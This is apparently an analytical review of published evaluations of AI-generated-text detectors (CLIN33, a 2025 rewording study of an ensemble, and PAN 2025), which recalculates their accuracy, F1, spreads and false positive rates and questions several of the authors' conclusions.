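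Average accuracy across genres decided the ranking. The prize announced for CLIN33 was for the best average over both languages and all conditions, but Lemmens, Hilte and colleagues (2024) report in the *Preface* to the journal volume that each language had its own winner, Elsevier for Dutch and van Halteren for English. The ranking did not reward consistency across genres, so no team had a reason to give up accuracy on news for a better result on poems.

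### Averages and spreads

These are the accuracies that Fivez and colleagues report for Dutch, with the spread calculated from them. Guessing gives 0.50 in every column.

| Dutch | News | Tweets | Reviews | Poetry | Columns | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| DetecTUM | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
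| Van Halteren | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Utrecht | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The Utrecht ensemble has the smallest spread and the highest worst score, 0.56 on poetry. It gives up 4 points of average accuracy for more even performance, which in principle is the trade a designer of steady detectors would want.

The advantage rests on very few texts. A detector that guesses on 100 poems will often score 0.05 above or below 0.50 by chance, so 0.56 is barely distinguishable from 0.53. If DetecTUM had classified seven more poems correctly, its spread would have matched Utrecht's. Leaving out poetry also changes the order. Over the other four genres, the spreads are 0.09 for Elsevier, 0.107 for DetecTUM, 0.110 for Utrecht and 0.14 for van Halteren. Elsevier then has both the highest average, 0.82, and the smallest spread, while Utrecht has the lowest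 average, 0.75.

Poetry has this effect because all four systems scored close to 0.50 on it. When every detector has nearly the same lowest score, the one with the lowest top score tends to have the smallest spread. Utrecht's top score, on news, was 5 to 7 points below the others', so some of its evenness came from doing worse on the easiest genre. Its 4-point lead on Dutch tweets is better evidence for the design, since it amounts to about 16 texts in 400, but it comes from only one genre.

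The English results are less favorable:

| English | News | Tweets | Reviews | Poetry | Columns | Open-source | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Halteren | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| DetecTUM | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Elsevier | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Utrecht | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

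DetecTUM had the smallest spread in English, followed by Utrecht. DetecTUM's average was also 8 points higher than Utrecht's, and it did better in every genre except columns. It used a single classifier on measured features, with no frozen encoders.

Choosing a detector for its small spread can mean choosing a less accurate one. Van Halteren's system has a larger spread than Utrecht's ensemble, yet it was more accurate by 12 points on news, 6 on tweets, 19 on reviews, and 14 each on columns and the open-source articles. Utrecht's ensemble was ahead only on poetry, by 2 poems in 100.

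The result on English tweets is a particularly bad sign for the frozen half of the ensemble. English tweets were the only combination of language and genre that the frozen encoders had already seen in training, yet Utrecht came last on them and first on Dutch tweets, which the encoders had never seen. The two sets of tweets differ in topic and difficulty, so this is not a controlled comparison, but there is no sign that the earlier training helped on English tweets, where it should have helped most.

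The ranking may not reliably show which of the four designs is better, because small choices changed the scores substantially. After the competition, van Halteren calculated that dropping the genre-specific models and weighting the remaining parts equally would have raised the Dutch average by 0.09, enough for first place, but lowered the English average by 0.035. Only 0.04 separated first from last in Dutch, so better tuning might have reversed that order. The English gap of 0.11 between first and last is harder to attribute to tuning.

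### What accuracy hides

Accuracy treats a missed AI text and a wrongly flagged human text alike. The report also gives F1, and on poetry the two measures look very different:

| Poetry | Dutch accuracy | Dutch F1 | English accuracy | English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| DetecTUM | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Van Halteren | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Elsevier | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

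Elsevier's system had an F1 of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.50 on poetry, which means it classified every poem as human, even though it was the only system with a dedicated poetry detector. The team had trained that detector on 2,700 human poems by seven authors and 2,100 ChatGPT counterparts.

Fivez and colleagues note that every system's F1 on Dutch poetry is below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, and they attribute the higher accuracies to noise. But a low F1 here mainly shows which label a system assigned more often. A detector that labelled every poem AI-generated would be as useless as Elsevier's, yet its F1 would be 0.67, higher than that of all four systems.

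Accuracy and F1 together show how many mistakes of each kind were made. If *E* is the total number of errors and *T* is the number of AI texts caught, then F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*). Utrecht's accuracy of 0.56 on 100 Dutch poems means 44 errors, and an F1 of 0.31 then gives *T* = 10. The ensemble caught 10 of the 50 AI poems and missed 40, so the other 4 errors were human poems flagged as AI. The same calculation for each genre gives the following approximate rates for the Utrecht ensemble. Because the published scores are rounded, the figures for news and Dutch tweets could be off by several points.

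| Utrecht ensemble | Dutch: AI texts caught | Dutch: human texts flagged | English: AI texts caught | English: human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90% | 10% | 80% | 6% |
| Tweets | 83% | 27% | 31% | 6% |
| Reviews | 70% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| Poetry | 20% | 8% | 44% | 14% |
| Columns | 26% | 6% | 79% | 9% |
| Open-source | – | – | 72% | 8% |

Measured this way, the ensemble is inconsistent. With the same threshold, it caught 83% of AI-written tweets in Dutch but 31% in English. It caught only about a quarter of AI-written columns in Dutch, compared with 79% in English. In Dutch, it caught at least about 70% of AI texts in each of the three genres it was trained on, but it labeled nearly all poems and columns human.

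The ensemble did best relative to its rivals on Dutch tweets, with an accuracy of 0.78, but it also flagged about 27% of the human tweets. Van Halteren's system had the lowest accuracy on those tweets, 0.58, because it caught only about one AI tweet in six, but it flagged almost no human ones. A moderator who planned to act on the detector's verdicts might well prefer van Halteren's system.

Utrecht's Dutch results look better when measured by F1. Its average of 0.62 equals Elsevier's, just below DetecTUM's 0.63 and above van Halteren's 0.56, and its spread is again the smallest, at 0.23. The results look better partly because the ensemble labelled more Dutch tweets as AI-generated than its rivals did, which helps its F1 score. In English, its average F1 was the lowest of the four, at 0.67.

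### A vote across all four systems

Fivez and colleagues also combined the four finished systems, labelling a text as AI-generated if at least two of them did. They call this a majority vote, although a two-two tie counts as AI. This rule suits these systems because they tended to miss AI texts in the harder genres.

| | News | Tweets | Reviews | Poetry | Columns | Open-source | Average | Spread |
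|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, Dutch | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.79 | – | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Vote, English | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Without any retraining, the vote averaged 3 points above the best single system in Dutch and 2 points above it in English. But its spread, 0.14 in Dutch and 0.13 in English, was the same as the average of its four members' spreads in each language. In Dutch, voting improved results in the three genres where the systems already did fairly well and left poetry at 0.53. On columns, it scored 5 points below Elsevier's system alone.

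The four systems mostly did badly in the same genres, so the spread did not narrow. Across the five Dutch genres, the correlations between pairs of systems' accuracies, calculated from the table, range from 0.66 to 0.92. These estimates are rough with so few genres, but the correlation is positive for every pair, even though the systems use very different methods.

The report gives another set of correlations, which are easy to misread. Between pairs of systems, the AI-or-human labels had correlations of 0.42 to 0.65 in Dutch and 0.43 to 0.73 in English. Fivez and colleagues took these as only moderately strong and therefore expected a good ensemble. But these are correlations between predictions, and accurate detectors agree because they are both right. For two detectors with accuracies *a* and *b* and unrelated errors, on balanced data where each calls half the texts AI:

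correlation between predictions = (2*a* − 1) × (2*b* − 1)

If their errors were independent, the predictions of two detectors that are each 80% accurate would have a correlation of 0.36, and those of two that are each 95% accurate would have a correlation of 0.81. Weak detectors can therefore share many of their mistakes even when their predictions are only moderately correlated.

Utrecht's mistakes seem to have overlapped less with Elsevier's than van Halteren's did. Over all 1,500 Dutch texts, Elsevier's system was right on about 79% and van Halteren's on about 76%. If their errors were unrelated, their predictions would have a correlation of about 0.3, and both would be wrong on about 5% of texts. The reported correlation is 0.65, which implies that both were wrong on roughly 15%. For Elsevier and Utrecht, the correlation of 0.42 implies about 9%, compared with 5% for unrelated errors.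 Utrecht's ensemble may therefore have helped the vote more than its own accuracy suggests, but the organisers give results only for the vote of all four systems, so its contribution is unknown.

The organisers also calculated a ceiling, the accuracy if a text counts as correctly classified whenever at least one of the four systems got it right. It averaged 0.91 in Dutch and 0.95 in English. If four people classified each text by tossing a coin, at least one of them would be right 94% of the time, so these high ceilings are no evidence that the systems have complementary strengths or that a better way of combining them would greatly improve accuracy. Fivez and colleagues themselves suspect that the high ceilings come from random noise.

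In each language, about 5% of texts were misclassified by all four systems, counting each text equally. If the systems' errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.3%. Dutch poetry was the extreme case, with a ceiling of 0.64. That ceiling counts all 50 human poems, because Elsevier's system called every poem human, plus the 14 AI poems that at least one system caught. The vote caught 3 of those 14. All four systems called the other 36 AI poems human, so no vote could have caught them.

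## The same ensemble when AI text is reworded

People who pass off AI text as their own can edit it first. In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues reworded AI texts from CLIN33 and tested their ensemble and four single models on the results. They conclude that the ensemble is the "most accurate and resilient" of the five. It had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on the original texts and after every kind of rewording. The claim of resilience is much weaker, because rewording changed the ensemble's classifications about as often as those of BERT or DistilBERT, and the model with the steadiest scores labeled nearly every text as AI.

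### Twelve kinds of rewording

The test texts were English and Dutch news articles, reviews and tweets, 120 of them AI-written. The team replaced individual words in the AI texts and left the human texts unchanged. The replacements were either synonyms or words suggested by a language model, with two variants of each. The team picked the words to replace either at random or with one of two methods for estimating which words most influenced a detector's score. Four kinds of replacement and three ways of picking words gave twelve rewritten conditions, and the unaltered text was a thirteenth.

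The ensemble's rivals were BERT, DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each on its own, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

Swapping single words is a fairly narrow test. Someone disguising AI text could also restructure sentences or rewrite whole passages, and the team leaves testing those changes to future work. The reworded versions all start from the same 120 texts, so the twelve conditions give much less information than twelve separate samples would.

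### Scores before any rewording

These are the F1 scores on unaltered text:

| | English news | English reviews | English tweets | Dutch news | Dutch reviews | Dutch tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| DistilBERT | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| BERT | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
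| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The ensemble scores highest in five of the six columns, but its scores are no more consistent than its rivals'. They range from 0.99 on Dutch news to 0.49 on Dutch reviews, with a spread of 0.17, the same as for DistilBERT and XGBoost. On Dutch reviews the ensemble's accuracy was 60%. If the 240 test texts were divided evenly, each column covers about 40 texts and the margin of error on that 60% is about 15 points, so the ensemble may have done no better than chance.

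Two-thirds of the ensemble's average lead over DistilBERT comes from Dutch news. In English, the lead is only 1 to 3 points in each genre.

Most of these scores are also higher than the ones the Utrecht design earned in the official CLIN33 test. The ensemble's accuracy on English tweets was 93%, compared with 63% in CLIN33, and its accuracy on Dutch news was 99%, compared with 90%. It scored lower only on Dutch reviews, at 60% compared with 70%. The 2025 version may be better, but it also had an easier test, because its test texts came from the same sample as its training texts. One sentence in the paper describes the test set as a tenth of the augmented data, which includes altered copies of each text. If that is right, copies of test texts could have been in the training data. However, the figure of 120 AI texts fits a split made before the copying.

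The published rows are also inconsistent with each other. On English tweets, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 45% of the tweets were AI-written, while XGBoost's imply at least 73%. Either one row must contain an error or the two rows must describe different texts, so differences of a few points in this table mean little.

### Average, spread and worst score

The next table covers all 13 conditions, with averages and spreads calculated from the team's scores. The last column estimates the false positive rate from accuracy and F1, as in the CLIN33 calculation, assuming that half of the 240 test texts were human-written. Rounding in the published scores could shift most of these estimates by about five points. The bottom row shows a hypothetical detector that labels every text as AI.

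| | Average F1 | Spread of F1 | Worst F1 | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 17% |
| DistilBERT | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 33% |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 21% |
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 25% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.68 | under 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 90% |
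| Always "AI" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

The ensemble has the highest average, 3 points above DistilBERT, but its spread (0.051) is about the same as DistilBERT's (0.048). Its F1 fell by as much as 19 points, compared with 17 for DistilBERT and 18 for BERT. Only XGBoost was clearly less steady than the ensemble.

The spreads also depend heavily on a single condition. A synonym swap aimed at influential words was the hardest rewrite for every detector except XLM-RoBERTa. It accounts for 58% of the ensemble's squared spread and 55% of DistilBERT's, and without it both spreads would fall to about 0.03. Most of the other rewrites did little damage. Under those that used a language model's suggestions, the ensemble's F1 stayed between 0.79 and 0.83. Testing more mild rewrites would therefore reduce the reported spread even if the detector stayed the same.

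With one of the two methods for finding influential words, targeted replacements usually reduced the detectors' performance less than random ones did, probably because they changed less of the text. The paper's general claim that targeted replacements often reduce performance more than random ones therefore rests mainly on the other method.

DistilBERT is the most useful comparison because it is a single small encoder and comes closest to the ensemble. On unaltered text, the ensemble caught about 100 of the 120 AI texts and DistilBERT about 104. After the hardest rewrite, each caught a little over half. The ensemble's F1 is higher because it wrongly flagged fewer human texts, about 20 compared with about 39 for DistilBERT. For many users, that would matter more than catching a few extra AI texts. But nobody had reworded the human texts, so the difference is not evidence that the ensemble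 resists rewording.

### A detector that always answers "AI"

XLM-RoBERTa is by far the steadiest of the five. It caught nearly every AI text, but it also flagged about nine in ten human texts, which makes it close to useless. On news in both languages, its recall is 1.00 and its accuracy equals its precision, which happens when a detector labels every text AI. Changing words in the AI texts barely changed its F1 because its answer hardly depended on the text.

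The hypothetical detector in the bottom row takes this to the limit. If a share π of the texts is AI-written, its precision is π and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A detector that always answers "AI" has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data, however the text is reworded. It therefore has a smaller spread and a higher worst F1 than all five real detectors, including the ensemble. Its average is only about a point below those of XGBoost and XLM-RoBERTa. It would also have beaten the ensemble's F1 on reviews. About 55% of the English reviews were AI-written, which gives it 0.71 against the ensemble's 0.70. Judging from the rows for Dutch, between 42% and 48% of those reviews were AI-written, which gives it at least 0.59 against 0.49.

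F1 can favor this behavior. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every example the same score, the threshold with the highest expected F1 is the one that labels everything positive. For example, if a detector calls a random share *q* of texts AI, its precision is about π, the share of texts that are AI, and its recall is about *q*. Its F1 is then about 2π*q* / (π + *q*), which rises with *q*. A developer who picks the threshold by F1 in a genre where the detector has learned nothing will therefore flag every human text. The Utrecht team used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so something else went wrong with XLM-RoBERTa, perhaps a failed training run.

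Research on image classifiers has a more general version of the problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs lie on a line divided into stripes whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. An attacker may move any point by up to the width of a stripe. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unmoved points, but the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe with the opposite label, so the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier can achieve a lower error under attack in this example.

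Their analysis splits the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + share of inputs classified correctly but close enough to the boundary to be pushed over it

A detector that always gives the same answer makes the second part zero but leaves the first part large. The number of AI texts whose label changes to "human" after a rewrite resembles the second part, so it can't by itself identify a good detector. The alternating stripes in the example are contrived to make the accurate classifier fragile, so the example doesn't show that a detector must give up accuracy to withstand rewording.

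Accuracy on balanced data partly solves the problem, since a detector that always answers "AI" scores only 0.50. The ensemble also has the highest worst-case accuracy, 0.69. But the always-"AI" detector's accuracy still has zero spread, so a designer who reports the spread also needs to report a measure of detection.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, build the two into one score. Their measure of detection is recall averaged over all false positive rates, with the weight halving for every 5 points of false positives, so that performance at low rates counts most. Their measure of stability uses σ, the standard deviation of the false positive rate across conditions:

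stability = e^(−λσ), with λ = 10 ln 2

The stability is 1 when the false positive rate never varies and 0.5 when σ is 0.1. The final score is the average detection figure times the stability, so a detector with a detection figure of 0.80 and a σ of 0.05 would score 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57. The always-"AI" detector would have a stability of 1, but its detection figure and final score would both be about 0.07 because it can't separate the two kinds of text.

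Multiplying prevents a detector's stability from hiding poor detection. The stability term's weakness is that Ayoobi and colleagues calculate each false positive rate at the best threshold for that condition, while someone using a detector normally has one threshold for everything. With a fixed threshold, the Utrecht experiment could not have revealed this kind of instability, because the human texts, and therefore each detector's false positive rate, were the same in all 13 conditions. Testing whether the rate varies requires different human texts, such as those from other genres or groups of writers.

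### Whether rewording misleads the ensemble less often

Mohammadi and colleagues also count "flips", the AI texts that a detector labelled AI before a rewrite and human afterwards. They conclude from these counts that ensembles are harder to deceive. The counts for synonym swaps are as follows:

| | Hardest rewrite (of 120) | All four aimed synonym rewrites (of 480) | One random synonym rewrite (of 120) |
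|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 33 | 63 | 20 |
| BERT | 31 | 62 | 20 |
| DistilBERT | 32 | 64 | 22 |
| XGBoost | 78 | 148 | 15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 3 | 9 | 2 |

The ensemble did much better than XGBoost on aimed rewrites, and the gap of 45 texts in 120 is far too large to be chance. But it did no better than BERT or DistilBERT. Under the random rewrite, even XGBoost lost fewer texts than the ensemble. The team points out that XLM-RoBERTa's low counts are artificial, because that model overpredicts AI.

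Under the hardest rewrite, the ensemble flipped on 33 of 120 texts, a rate of 27.5% with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. BERT flipped on 31, and a difference of two texts is well within chance. Because both detectors classified the same texts, only the texts on which one flipped and the other didn't can separate them. The difference would be clearest if the ensemble flipped on all 31 of BERT's texts and two more, but even that would be no better evidence than two coin tosses that come up the same. The sample is also too small to prove that the detectors are equal. If their flips were unrelated, a true difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

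A raw count of flips also makes detectors that miss many unaltered AI texts look better, since a text already labelled human can't flip. By the estimates above, BERT caught only about 85 of the 120 unaltered AI texts, and the hardest rewrite flipped about 36% of those to human, compared with 33% for the ensemble and 31% for DistilBERT. This correction puts the ensemble slightly ahead of BERT, but the differences are still small.

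The flip count omits AI texts that a detector catches only after rewording. Under one rewrite with model-suggested words, BERT and DistilBERT each stopped catching 11 AI texts, or 9%, but BERT's accuracy fell by only about a point and DistilBERT's stayed the same. Because the human texts were unchanged, each detector must have started catching at least seven AI texts it had missed before. This is plausible because words suggested by a language model can make a text look more machine-written. A fair count would subtract these gains from the losses.

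The experiment may have put the ensemble at a disadvantage. According to the paper's abstract, the team identified influential words from the ensemble's own predictions. If it used the same rewritten texts for every detector, the rewrites targeting those words were tailored to the ensemble, and matching BERT and DistilBERT on them would be a modest achievement. However, XGBoost's collapse under the hardest rewrite is hard to reconcile with this, since rewrites tailored to the ensemble would probably hurt the ensemble most. Under the random synonym rewrite, which was tailored to no detector, the ensemble again lost about as many texts as the two single encoders.

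### What could explain the better average

The team never tested the frozen or the fresh encoders alone, so the ensemble's higher accuracy doesn't show that freezing helps. The training data may also have differed, because the ensemble's frozen half was first trained on AuTexTification's English texts. The team describes a final training stage on the augmented CLIN33 texts but doesn't specify whether BERT, DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa also went through the earlier stage. If they didn't, the comparison mixes the effect of combining encoders with the effect of more data. Testing a single encoder trained on both datasets would separate these effects.

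The ensemble was 99% accurate on Dutch news, where no single encoder exceeded 68%. The choice of encoders may explain this jump, which extra English data is unlikely to have caused. The paper calls one rival "BERT-base", which usually means the English model, whereas the Utrecht design has used a multilingual BERT. If BERT and DistilBERT were English versions, their Dutch scores mostly reflect how little Dutch they were trained on. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on many languages, but on its own it labelled nearly everything as AI. The ensemble's largest lead may therefore come from having a working multilingual encoder, which a single model could have too.

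The results suggest one benefit of joining vectors instead of voting. If BERT, DistilBERT and this XLM-RoBERTa voted, XLM-RoBERTa would almost always vote "AI", so the majority would be "AI" whenever either of the others agreed. The vote would then flag nearly every human text that BERT or DistilBERT flagged, and DistilBERT by itself flagged 33% of human texts. A head trained on joined vectors can give an uninformative encoder little weight, and the ensemble's false positive rate of about 17% is consistent with that.

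## PAN 2025: two ensembles and the single model that beat them

PAN 2025 was a stricter test than the Utrecht team's rewording experiment, because the organisers ran each finished detector on texts that its designers had never seen. Two of the 24 teams built ensembles on pre-trained encoders and experimented with freezing the encoders. Both ensembles scored about 0.99 in validation, a trial run on practice texts with known labels, but the teams finished 10th and 18th. A single language model with a frozen base and trained adapters came first, with the best average and very even scores.

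### The texts

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams received 23,707 training texts and 3,589 validation texts, a little over 60% of them AI-written. The human texts were essays by volunteers in studies of writing style, passages from 19th-century novels, and US news articles from 2021. For the essays and novels, GPT-4o summarised each human text, and other language models then wrote a new text from the summary in the original author's style.

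The official test had about 5,400 texts, mostly from the same sources, with several surprises:

- The organisers had kept all texts by OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini out of the training data.
- Some prompts told a model to disguise its style, for instance by writing like a seven-year-old or putting verbs at the end of sentences. The organisers also ran some AI texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model.
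- Some human essays came from people who had tried to hide their own style.
- ELOQUENT, a partner competition, supplied 285 AI texts meant to fool the detectors. Its entrants worked from summaries of 22 human texts, ranging from the Book of Esther to the Maastricht Treaty. Some translated their AI texts into another language and back, and one set replaced letters with lookalikes.

Only the ELOQUENT texts brought in unfamiliar subject matter, so the test covers new ways of disguising AI-generated text more thoroughly than new genres. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), who continued the task the following year, write in *Overview of PAN 2026* that this was intentional.

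### How PAN ranks detectors

The organisers calculated five measures on each of eleven subsets of the test: AUROC, F1, C@1, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, and 1 minus the average squared error of the scores. They averaged the measures within each subset and then averaged the subsets, so each subset counts for one eleventh of the final score, whatever its size. False positive rates appear next to the ranking but don't affect it.

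Four of the eleven subsets contain no human texts, and on average about 85% of a subset's texts are AI-generated. A detector that labels everything as AI therefore gets a high F1. One entry on PAN's leaderboard did label every text as AI, and its F1 was 0.906, compared with 0.905 for the Bucharest team and 0.890 for the Dublin team. It also scored slightly higher than Dublin on C@1, with 0.848 against 0.844. Its other scores lowered it to 21st place, still ahead of three teams.

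The organisers initially miscalculated the scores on the ELOQUENT subset. Although this subset makes up only about 6% of the test, correcting the error changed the leaderboard substantially. The winner's score rose from 0.899 to 0.989, and the Bucharest team fell from 6th place to 10th. *mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025), which describes the winning detector, reproduces the early leaderboard. The official scores below are the corrected ones.

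### Dublin: five frozen layers and a choice of ensembles

Pudasaini, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Text Detection with Frozen Pretrained Encoders and Ensemble Learning*, fine-tuned six pre-trained models on PAN's training texts. Among them were DeBERTa, multilingual BERT and Longformer, a model built for long documents. The team also compared full fine-tuning with a version that kept the first five layers frozen. The three models in this comparison have 24 layers each, so most of every model could still change. These are the accuracies on English texts from a different 2025 competition, held at the COLING conference:

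| | Fully fine-tuned | First five layers frozen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.808 | 0.835 | +0.027 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.729 | 0.771 | +0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.796 | 0.748 | −0.048 |

Freezing improved detection for two of the three models but made RoBERTa worse, which contradicts the team's conclusion that it "consistently" helped. RoBERTa lost more than either of the other models gained, and the average gain over all three was 0.7 points.

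The team lists 3,000 COLING texts, but all six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/750, which suggests that this comparison used only 750. With 750 texts, two equally good models could differ by about 4 points by chance, or by less if they tend to fail on the same texts. DeBERTa's gain is within that margin, XLM-RoBERTa's is at its edge, and RoBERTa's loss is outside it. The team gives only one result for each version, so readers can't tell how much retraining the models would change the accuracies.

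RoBERTa's earlier training may explain the loss. The team used a version that OpenAI had already trained to recognise text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Freezing its lower layers preserves the effects of that training on them, and features suited to GPT-2 may hurt detection of newer text. The other two models had only general pre-training. This explanation fits the results, but with only three models to compare, it is a guess.

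For the ensembles, the team gave the models' probabilities to a second stage that combined them. The methods included soft voting (averaging), stacking, bagging and gradient boosting. Bagging trains many copies of a simple classifier on random resamples of the data and pools their answers. Gradient boosting trains small classifiers one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The F1 scores were as follows:

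| | COLING texts | PAN validation texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 0.795 | 0.966 |
| Best single model | 0.838 (Longformer) | 0.977 (DeBERTa) |
| Bagging, decision trees | 0.840 | 0.988 |
| Bagging, support vector classifiers | 0.832 | 0.989 |
| Soft voting | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.825 | 0.988 |
| Stacking | 0.820 | 0.987 |

On the COLING texts, the best ensemble beat the best single model by 0.002, which would be about seven texts in 3,000. The other four ensembles scored below Longformer. In its conclusion, the team reports an F1 of 0.872 for the best ensemble on this dataset, 3.5 points above the best single model, but none of its tables contains that figure.

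A better argument for the ensembles, from the same table, is that averaging protected against picking the wrong model, even though it didn't beat the best one. Longformer was the best single model on the COLING texts but the worst on PAN's validation texts. A developer with only the PAN texts would have picked DeBERTa, which scored 0.808 on the COLING texts. Soft voting scored 0.832 on the same texts and needs no labelled texts to set its weights.

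The validation scores are harder to interpret. The ensembles' accuracies on PAN's texts are all multiples of 1/718, and 718 is a fifth of the validation set, so the team probably trained the combining stage on the other four-fifths and tested it on that fifth. If so, the best ensembles made 11 mistakes and the worst made 14, which is too small a difference to rank them. The combining stage would also have learned which models to weight most heavily from texts very similar to the test texts.

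The Dublin entry's F1 fell from 0.989 to 0.890 on the official test. It missed 15.9% of AI texts, flagged 7.7% of human texts as AI, and came 18th with an overall score of 0.891. The organisers' baseline, a linear classifier that uses only the frequencies of 1,000 words and short phrases, scored higher, at 0.922.

This result may not be evidence about freezing, because the ensembles may have contained no frozen layers, despite the paper's title. The scores the team lists for the ensemble's members match those of the fully fine-tuned versions to the last digit, including 0.8080 for DeBERTa and 0.7960 for the OpenAI version of RoBERTa. The team also doesn't specify which ensemble it submitted.

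### Bucharest: four classifiers on one frozen model

Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, froze their encoder completely. They passed each text through Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion weights, and took a vector from its last layer. They trained four conventional classifiers on these vectors: two linear probes (logistic regression and a support vector machine) and two classifiers that use decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM). A majority vote of the four decided the final prediction.

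In validation, the vote had an F1 of 0.993, slightly below the 0.995 of logistic regression alone, a difference of about ten texts in 3,589. This is unsurprising, since all four classifiers take the same vector as input. If the frozen model represents an AI-written story almost exactly as it represents a human one, none of them can tell the two apart. The two tree-based classifiers were also the weakest, with an F1 of 0.991 each, but their votes counted as much as the others'.

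The team also fine-tuned several language models with LoRA adapters, and one of these makes a fair comparison with the frozen version because it has the same base:

| | F1 in validation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen, logistic regression | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, frozen, vote of four | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, adapters | 0.993 |
| Mistral 7B, adapters | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapters | 0.997 |

Freezing the model did not lower scores on familiar text. The adapters may have done better with more training, since the team trained them on only half a pass through the data. But with validation scores this close to 1, one method can't score much higher than another.

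It isn't certain which of these systems came 10th, because the leaderboard lists only the run name, "tangy-arch", and the organisers describe both the vote and the fine-tuned models as the team's work. The vote is more likely, since the team calls it its "final approach".

The published measures don't settle the matter. If a detector outputs only 0 or 1, its C@1 must equal 1 minus its average squared error. The ranked run's C@1 is 0.869, while 1 minus its average squared error is 0.890, so it must have produced graded scores. The two values also differ for the vote in validation, so the team's "majority vote" produced graded scores too, perhaps by averaging the classifiers' probabilities.

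Whichever system Bucharest submitted, it rarely flagged human texts. Its false positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 10.6% for the word-frequency baseline, but it missed 14.2% of AI texts, while the baseline missed 9.3%. The baseline ranked higher overall, with 0.922 against 0.916. A teacher worried about accusing honest students would still be better off with the Bucharest system as submitted. But some of that advantage depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold would have reduced the baseline's false positives too, and the baseline had the higher AUROC, 0.963 against 0.945.

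### From validation to the official test

Single models also lost accuracy between validation and the official test. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025), in *Team Advacheck at PAN*, trained one DeBERTa encoder with separate heads for authorship, genre and the family of the generating model. Its overall score fell from 0.9995 to 0.924. The next table compares overall scores, with the Bucharest validation score taken from the vote:

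| | Validation | Official test | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko | – | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Advacheck | 0.9995 | 0.924 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.978 | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Bucharest | 0.995 | 0.916 | 1.1% | 14.2% |
| Dublin | 0.986–0.989 | 0.891 | 7.7% | 15.9% |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.877 | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

Binoculars, whose score fell the least, compares how well two versions of a Llama model predict a text. Its developers never trained it on labelled texts, and the organisers used the validation set only to choose its threshold. That left almost nothing fitted to PAN's texts that could stop working in the official test. It was also the least accurate detector in the table, so the small fall is only weak evidence in its favour.

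The validation scores come from one pool of texts and the official scores are averages over eleven subsets, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, validation didn't predict the order in the official test. Advacheck, Bucharest and Dublin all scored within about 1.4 points of perfect in validation. The word-frequency baseline scored lower than all three but overtook two of them in the official test.

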